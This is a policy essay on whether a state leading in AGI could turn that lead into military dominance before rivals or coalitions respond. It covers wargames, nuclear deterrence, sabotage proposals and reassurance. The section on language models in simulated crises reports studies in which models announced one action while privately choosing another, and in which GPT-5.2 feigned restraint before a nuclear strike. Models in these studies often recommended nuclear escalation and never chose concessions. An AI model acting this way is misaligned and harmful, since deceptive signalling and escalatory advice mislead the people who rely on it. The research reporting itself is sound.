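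The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had to respond, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even at some risk to stability between the United States and China. Those who worried more about its dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Before choosing, players wanted to know whether the claims about AI were true, and they thought the government needed a way to find out quickly.

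The aggressive options would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players often favoured public investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. But Congress normally has to approve the spending, agencies usually consult the public before changing rules, and people need clearances to see classified data. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to object.

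A government that skips such steps can act quickly, but its promises may not last. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 by executive action, without a Senate vote. It left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Allies deciding whether to build their defence around a fast promise from the United States, France or Japan would have reason to ask whether the next government would keep it.

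RAND's players were a mixture of officials and researchers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a related scenario, which 50 people played over four runs. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants, including senior officials. These exercises help find gaps in a government's preparations, but two hours of role-play are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do. Since the players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency all advised one government, neither scenario shows how long several governments would take to agree.

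The Robot Insurgency scenario shows where faster analysis could help most. Players faced a huge cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan. If terrorists or an AI system that nobody controlled were responsible, they wanted China's cooperation. They could not do both, so they needed to identify the attacker first. A coalition would face the same problem in several capitals at once. A tool that identified the attacker in hours could save allies weeks of argument if they all trusted it.

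Similar exercises in Europe gave more direct evidence of slow diplomacy. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) describes three that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using an AI model that the government itself had funded. The officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also relied on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. They wanted help from other countries but found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

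### Language models in simulated crises

If people are too slow, governments may be tempted to let AI recommend the response or even carry it out. The US Army has rehearsed part of this problem with US Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. In the exercise, set in 2027, an adversary's AI attacked the Army's networks arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's chief cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, according to Breaking Defense.

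Experiments with language models give reasons for caution when the decisions are political. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it would do and then privately chose what it would actually do. Only some scenarios had a deadline.

| Model | Games won against the others without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
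| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the rest of the story's. The percentages are also rough because there were so few games. The simulation also randomly replaced some choices with worse ones to imitate accidents, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars.

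In one of those games, GPT-5.2 behaved with restraint for 18 turns while its conventional position got worse. On the last turn, Gemini relied on that record to forecast a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear strike. An AI analyst that studied a leading state's years of peaceful trade could misjudge the threat it posed in the same way, since past conduct is a poor guide to what a state will do when its situation changes. Human analysts make this mistake too, but governments that all use similar models might make it at the same time.

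No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The same behavior would be a serious defect in an adviser on coalitions, because partners usually have to make concessions to each other. But the models faced an enemy in a nuclear crisis, so the result does not show that they would refuse to compromise with an ally.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested whether AI models give consistent advice when asked the same question repeatedly. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country that the model was advising and, in some, the wording. They put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model's five answers all matched for only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for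 Google's. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others.

On these figures, if five allied staffs each asked the same model about the same crisis once, they would all get the same recommendation less than half the time. In practice, each would ask on behalf of its own country, which would make the answers differ more. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this variation may be sound advice, because countries have different doctrines.

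Advice on cooperation also varied by model. Zhipu's GLM declined to join or support arms-control agreements in 72% of answers and Google's Gemini in 69%, while Baidu's ERNIE cooperated in 59%. Part of the reluctance came from the format, which allowed only two answers. In a small follow-up that let models reject both options and suggest another, they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, always proposing conditional cooperation. Real diplomats would say something similar, but the main test didn't allow it. The test also left out consulting allies.

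Earlier studies found similar problems. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated 14-day crisis in which five models chose among 27 actions and none ever de-escalated. It also describes a test with 400 foreign-policy scenarios, some of them about alliances, in which the models differed widely and were most aggressive when they played the United States. Payne notes that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame.

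All these models are older than the best ones of autumn 2026. Newer ones may be more consistent, but that would not be enough. In Jensen and colleagues' test, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Inconsistency is easier to manage than bias, because a staff can ask a model the same question a hundred times in a few minutes and see how much the answers vary. Experienced people still have to judge whether the usual answer is a good one, which reduces the time the model saves.

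### Delays that better analysis would not remove

Some governments delay on purpose. Tran describes how South Korea, Singapore and India put off commitments in the rivalry between the United States and China to keep access to both. A country that commits too early may be tied to the wrong technology or become an enemy of the side that wins. If AI helped such a country analyze these risks faster, the country might decide to join a coalition, or it might see clearer reasons to wait.

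If a coalition needs every member's consent, domestic politics in one country can delay it, however quickly AI helps the others decide. When the EU and Canada were ready to sign their trade agreement in October 2016, the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of fewer than four million people, held it up until it got assurances. Several national parliaments had still not ratified the agreement in 2025.

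Governments can already act quickly after an open attack, as they did over Ukraine in 2022, so AI could help more before a crisis than during one. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' study wanted thresholds agreed in advance and international arrangements that could start quickly. AI could help a few diplomats prepare detailed agreements for many possible situations, translate them and test them in exercises. Parliaments could then approve some of these agreements, to take effect under set conditions, so that part of the negotiation and the slow step of ratification would be finished before any warning. But politicians would have to spend time and goodwill on a danger that might never come, which the governments of the 1930s were reluctant to do.

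Mistrust is harder to reduce if the coalition's tools come from the country it is trying to balance. This problem would be worst for a coalition facing an American lead, since Maven and many of the best models are American. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off two models showed how suddenly access could end. A supplier could also influence the advice its tools give, and a ministry might not notice. Even with an honest supplier, allies that depend on the same few models can all make the same error, as Pozniak and Sania warn.

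The leader could also use better AI against the coalition's diplomacy. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could infer from public behaviour roughly what a cabinet had said in private. A leader with this ability would know which member was closest to leaving and the least it would accept to leave, and could make that member an offer before the others had finished consulting each other. The leader would also need only one government's approval.

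A coalition could avoid some of this by running open models on its own computers. These models are some months behind the best closed ones, which hardly matters for translating a treaty or comparing delivery records, but matters much more for detecting deception by a state with a better model or keeping negotiating positions secret from that state.

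## Could the leader gain a military advantage before others respond?

A leader would probably need several years to turn a lead in AI into armed forces that could defeat another great power, although it could gain an advantage in computer networks much sooner. Even with better forces, it might be unable to conquer a rival whose nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack. Researchers disagree about whether AI would make those weapons vulnerable. A rival that feared that its weapons were becoming vulnerable might attack before the leader was ready.

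### From output to usable force

During the conversion lag, a government has to move money into defence, engineers have to design and test weapons, and factories have to make them in quantity. The armed forces then have to supply the weapons to their units, train people to use them, and develop a doctrine, meaning a shared method of fighting with them.

The United States went through all these steps after 1940, when it already had the world's largest economy but an army smaller than those of many European states. Congress approved a huge naval expansion in July 1940 and conscription in September. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft that year and 96,000 in 1944. American troops fought in North Africa from late 1942 but did not land in France until June 1944, four years after rearmament began.

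Peacetime programmes take longer. The F-35 fighter took fourteen years to go from its main development contract in 2001 to its first combat-ready squadron. The ranges below are rough estimates based on programmes like these.

| Step | Peacetime | Emergency | What AI and robots might speed up | What would stay slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budgets | About 2 years from plan to spending | Weeks or months | Planning and paperwork | Votes, and cuts or taxes to pay for it |
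| Research and design | 5–10 years | 1–3 years | Simulation, software, engineering | Physical tests |
| Production | 2–5 years, longer for submarines | 1–3 years | Factory labour, cheaper parts | New factories, shipyards, rare materials |
| Fielding | 1–3 years | Months | Supply planning, maintenance | Bases and transport |
| Training and doctrine | 2 years to more than 10 | 1–2 years | Simulators, weapons without crews | Large exercises, commanders' habits |

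Suppose a weapon needs one year for budgets, six for design, four for production, one for fielding and two for training, fourteen years in total. If AI made design ten times faster and everything else twice as fast, the total would fall to 4.6 years. Making design instant would save only another seven months. A determined leader could go faster by overlapping steps, as happened in the Second World War.

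Money would limit the leader less in a fast-growing economy. If American output grew by 30% in a year, the extra output would be worth about ten times the current military budget. But James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the leader would still have to organise the use of that output. Even if AGI produced an excellent design for drone swarms, people would have to build factories and settle thousands of details, and they would disagree because their interests differ. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever state reforms its defence industry best, which depends more on politics than on AI. According to a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), the American armed forces may also have to change how they traditionally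 operate before they can exploit AI.

Scientific progress could therefore far outpace the replacement of equipment. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. In their scenario, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's life. The navy could not replace its submarines that quickly, but an attacker would also have to build the new sensors and spread them across the oceans.

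Cyber weapons have the shortest lag because they need no factories. Fearon accepts that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, if it could remove every intruder from its own networks and disable its opponent's networks. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides could break into each other's systems, neither could trust its own equipment in a complex operation, and both might be more cautious.

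### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, the clearest modern case of a state holding a weapon that nobody else could match. The Manhattan Project produced the first bombs about three years after the government approved a full-scale effort in 1942, at a cost of about $2 billion. The stockpile figures below are those the American government later declassified, and some historians' estimates are higher.

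| Year | American bombs | Main events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japan surrenders |
| 1946 | 9 | Moscow opposes an American plan for international control of atomic energy |
| 1947 | 13 | Communists complete their takeover of Poland |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists seize power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends in May, the Soviet Union tests a bomb in August, and Communists win the Chinese civil war |
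| 1950 | 299 | The Korean War begins |

The American atomic monopoly helped end the war with Japan, although historians dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. It also helped the United States shrink its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years. But it did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe or stop the Berlin blockade, which cargo planes broke. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the crisis, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

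The atomic bomb worked, but in the early years the Americans had few bombs, few suitable aircraft and few trained crews, and a team needed about two days to assemble one bomb. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response, and most Americans would have opposed a war against a recent ally. The American stockpile did not become large until after the monopoly had ended.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Spies at the Manhattan Project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design that Soviet scientists copied. Knowing that a bomb was possible also helped them, much as OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have helped its competitors. The Soviet Union had no equal partner, so it was balancing internally.

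The American nuclear advantage outlasted the monopoly, because for several more years the Soviet Union had few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them to American cities. A country that leads in AI might use such a period better than the United States did under Truman. The United States took four years to go from two bombs to 170 because plutonium and enriched uranium were scarce, and robots might build the plants to produce them sooner. But the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union, even with the world's largest economy and a monopoly on the decisive weapon of the time.

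### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the next monopoly could be different. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI suddenly began improving very fast. A few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. The owner of the better systems could have superhuman hackers, billions of drones, and factories that made thousands of interceptors for every missile aimed at it. Aschenbrenner expects these capabilities to overcome even nuclear deterrents.

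Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang take a similar view. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes them comparing a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out the thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs who fought beside the Spaniards. Smallpox also helped Cortés, and the conquest took about two years.

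A large research lead may bring only a brief military advantage if weapons are slow to build. Suppose AI made research ten times faster, so that a six-month lead was worth five years of ordinary research, but each new weapon still took two years to build in quantity after its design was ready. A rival six months behind could start building the same weapon eighteen months before the leader's were ready, and the leader's weapons would arrive only six months before the rival's. The lead matters much more if the leader can use its designs at once, as with cyberattacks, or if its research advantage keeps widening while both sides build.

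Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability improved extremely rapidly or suddenly and the improvement undermined nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were slower, rivals could keep up with their own projects. Even if both conditions held, rivals who saw it coming could interfere before the project was finished. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the improvement would be sudden. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and a working product.

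History also suggests that armed forces are slow to absorb new technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state's ability to adopt an innovation depends on its cost and on how much the armed forces have to reorganise. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but it was the Japanese and American navies that showed in 1941 and 1942 what large groups of carriers could do. Research on electricity by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, cited by Katzke and Futerman, finds that technologies with many uses change armed forces broadly but after a long delay. AI is more like electricity than like the aircraft carrier, so its full effects on warfare may take longer to appear than its first effects on computer networks.

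Rivals can also be slow to copy new weapons. Germany's first dreadnought battleship entered service in 1909, three years after the British original, but China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about twelve years after the American F-22. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argue that modern weapons are so complex that knowing how one works is no longer enough to build it. A leader that turned its economic advantage into a military one within three years might therefore keep it for a decade, though a leader that took ten years would gain little. But better AI could make copying easier by supplying much of the missing engineering skill.

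### Why a nuclear-armed state might hold out alone

Fearon thinks none of this would let the leader conquer a state with a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Before nuclear weapons, an invader had to defeat a country's army to destroy the country, so a weak state needed a strong ally. Now a nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities even if its own army is losing. North Korea has half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion without a major ally's help. It has also not disarmed, despite the huge American lead in warheads.

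Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer opponent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of Russia in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American economy is about fifteen times larger than Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage on anything Moscow considers vital.

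For China or Russia, internal balancing with nuclear weapons could thus replace a coalition as protection against conquest. It would do less to protect their trade, influence or territory they did not regard as vital. It would not directly protect middle powers without nuclear weapons, including Japan, Germany, South Korea, Canada and Australia. They currently rely on American nuclear weapons, which would be of little use against the United States if it were the leader.

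Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but their forces are small. Each normally keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker would have far fewer targets to find than it would against Russia or China. Britain also draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the United States. A coalition against an overbearing America would therefore depend mostly on the French deterrent, unless China joined.

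### Could AI make nuclear weapons vulnerable?

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications leaders would use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survived. Advocates and critics of each route mostly agree about the physics but disagree about cost and whether the defender would have time to adapt.

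| Part of the deterrent | How AI might weaken it | Why it might survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submarines | Satellites and underwater drones could combine faint signals to find them | Oceans are huge, noisy and almost opaque to radar, and decoys are cheap |
| Mobile launchers | Radar satellites could watch them constantly | They can hide in tunnels and move, and the state can build more |
| Command networks | AI could find weaknesses that delay or confuse a launch | Isolated systems and codes on paper are hard to attack from outside |
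| Missiles in flight | Mass-produced interceptors in space could stop the survivors | Decoys, missiles that change course, and weapons that do not fly through space |

An attacker would need extraordinary reliability. If it had to destroy 100 launchers and had an independent 99% chance with each, it would destroy them all only 37% of the time. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance with each. Missile defence would help a great deal, but if each surviving launcher fired three warheads and interceptors stopped 90% of them, the attacker would still have about a one-in-four chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. It also could not test the whole system beforehand. Real failures would probably not be independent, since one wrong assumption could let many launchers survive together.

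In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could supply this reliability. He thinks disarming a nuclear power has always been possible but too expensive. He compares what one side pays to add a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is hopeless. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leader alone, even without better robots. The leader could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also cut the deaths from an attack from millions to tens of thousands, which could make political leaders less reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

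Pimpale's numbers support this conclusion less strongly than he suggests. A tenfold saving would reduce the cost of the $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. His example of a $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold saving. His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51% of their money on making and launching their products and the rest on research and administration. If AI made all research and administration free but production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. Even then, a tenfold saving would require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80%. He argues that this is possible because much of the price of parts is really the suppliers' own engineering costs, but it would require savings throughout the supply chain.

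Defenders would also respond. They could build decoys, more launchers and quieter submarines, and AI could help them too. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at finding hidden weapons, and so could strengthen deterrence. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

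It is less clear how quickly countermeasures would arrive. Fearon points to Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia developed partly because it feared American missile defences. Russia unveiled it in 2018, sixteen years after the United States left the treaty that had limited such defences. Russia had time because its existing missiles could still overwhelm the American system. A state facing a leader with AGI might have much less time, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change her conclusion.

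The leading state may therefore have brief openings to attack, but it would not necessarily use them. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy often tracked Soviet submarines well but never tried to destroy them all. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely because a president would have to trust an untested system with millions of lives. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

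### Why a state that expects to fall behind might attack

A rival may consider stopping the leader early even if it is not certain that the leader will become invulnerable. The leader would gain from promising not to abuse its future power, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it had that power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the standard example of how this problem can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other.

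A simplified version of the model shows the logic. Two states are dividing something they both value. The rival's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ next year. War costs it *c*, as a share of the whole stake, and *δ* is the weight of the future compared with this year. The most the leader can offer now is everything at stake this year. Later it will offer only as much as the rival could expect from fighting then. The rival does better by attacking now if

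*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *δ*) + *δ* × max(0, *p*₂ − *c*).

In the table, the rival starts with an even chance of winning, and *δ* is 0.9, so this year is worth a tenth of the total.

| Situation | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning falls to 10%, war costs 30% | 20% | 10% | Attack |
| Chance falls only to 45%, war costs 30% | 20% | 23.5% | Wait |
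| Chance falls to 10%, but war costs 60% | −10% | 10% | Wait |
| Chance falls to 10%, war costs 30%, but the rival trusts a promise of 30% later | 20% | 37% | Wait |

How fast power shifts matters more than how far it eventually shifts. A state that loses a little ground each year may find waiting slightly better every time and never fight, even if it ends up powerless. Savic and Shirkey found that states in the 1930s were similarly tempted to postpone rearmament. Nuclear weapons can also prevent wars over shifting power because they make attacking very dangerous.

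Japan's decision in 1941 fits the first row reasonably well. The United States had cut off its oil and begun to build a much larger navy. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to shrink from about 70% of American strength that year to about 30% by 1944, so they preferred to fight at once. But states often decline such opportunities. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, and American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but did not.

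### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that sought a monopoly on superintelligence. Methods would range from covert interference to physical attacks. Each state would expect an attack if it sought a monopoly, so none would try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed.

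Mazarr thinks the comparison with Cold War deterrence is backwards. That deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to do so. He also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither government would have a clear sign of when to act. A project that passed the critical point unnoticed might already be able to defend itself. The two governments would therefore watch each other almost paranoidly and have many chances to misread what they saw.

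Supporters of the proposal reply, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that building superintelligence gives states reasons for conflict whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Clear rules could then make sabotage less likely to start a war than improvised attacks would. The point about motives is fair, but it does not answer Mazarr's objection that the warning signs would be unclear. Outsiders can see data centres but cannot easily see progress in algorithms.

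Game theory gives some support to both sides. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a simple one-round model of a race between the United States and China, and finds that cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth but that both countries sabotage each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that two countries tend to race when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks, and that cooperation is more stable when the risks are larger. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that nobody race and races only if it expects the others to. These models disagree because they assume different rewards for winning, which depend on whether a government thinks it could safely control superintelligence or sees it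 as a shared danger.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two researchers at RAND, propose making early attacks unnecessary instead of threatening them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it. They model this approach on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

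Mazarr's own plan is close to this. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would collect better intelligence on each other, keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind, and prepare power grids, networks and the public for attacks. He considers this preparation the most important part.

The effects of resilience depend on who has it. A lagging state that protects its networks and weapons takes longer to defeat, which gives a slow coalition more time to respond. If the leader protects its data centres, rivals can no longer stop it by sabotage, and a rival that had counted on sabotage may attempt it before the protection is complete. Resilience also costs money, and the leader will usually have more to spend. In Fearon's account, though, a defender can keep a few nuclear weapons safe without matching the leader's spending.

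### Can the leader reassure others?

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a preventive war would be very damaging even if the United States won. They identify two obstacles. A government that keeps its word while others can punish it may not do so once they cannot. The government can also change, through an election or because power changes the people who hold it.

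Public promises of restraint would give other states limited reassurance. Ordinary promises are more believable because a government that breaks them may lose votes at home and trust abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states could do little to a country with overwhelming power. An aggressive government could also act with restraint until it had the advantage.

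Patell and Guest look for measures that would make a US attack difficult or impossible, rather than just embarrassing. These include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, changing who can authorise the use of the most powerful systems, and, more speculatively, giving rivals defensive technology. Each measure would have to keep constraining the government even if it wanted to escape.

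Uncertainty makes it easier to reassure a rival. The rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If it gives each an even chance, it puts the danger at one in eight. Reassurance that halved the last probability would lower the danger to one in sixteen, which might be enough to prevent a desperate attack.

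Aschenbrenner's plan is weak by this standard. He would have America offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence. China could hardly refuse, but by then America would have little reason to keep its promises. The offer might also come too late, because if China saw defeat approaching, it would have the strongest reason to act before then.

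### Can these responses replace a coalition?

For a state with a secure nuclear force, deterrence can replace a coalition as protection against invasion for as long as that force survives. For other states, the responses mostly gain time. Neither sabotage nor a promise of restraint by the leader would close the growth gap. Sabotage might set the leader back by a year or two, but the leader would rebuild with better protection and a strong reason to retaliate. A promise of restraint might calm the leader's rivals until they caught up, and Patell and Guest note that it would not have to be permanent to do so.

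A coalition that needs six years before it can act gains nothing from a two-year delay if its members respond by postponing their decisions. The best use of the delay would probably be to protect nuclear forces and computer networks, because these take years to replace and the members can do much of the work before they agree on anything else.

Some middle powers might build their own nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan have advanced nuclear industries, and by many estimates either could build a first weapon within a few years. This could be faster than forming a coalition, but a single weapon would not provide a secure second-strike capability. Either country would have to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and until its forces could survive an attack, it would give the leader and its neighbours the same reason to strike early.
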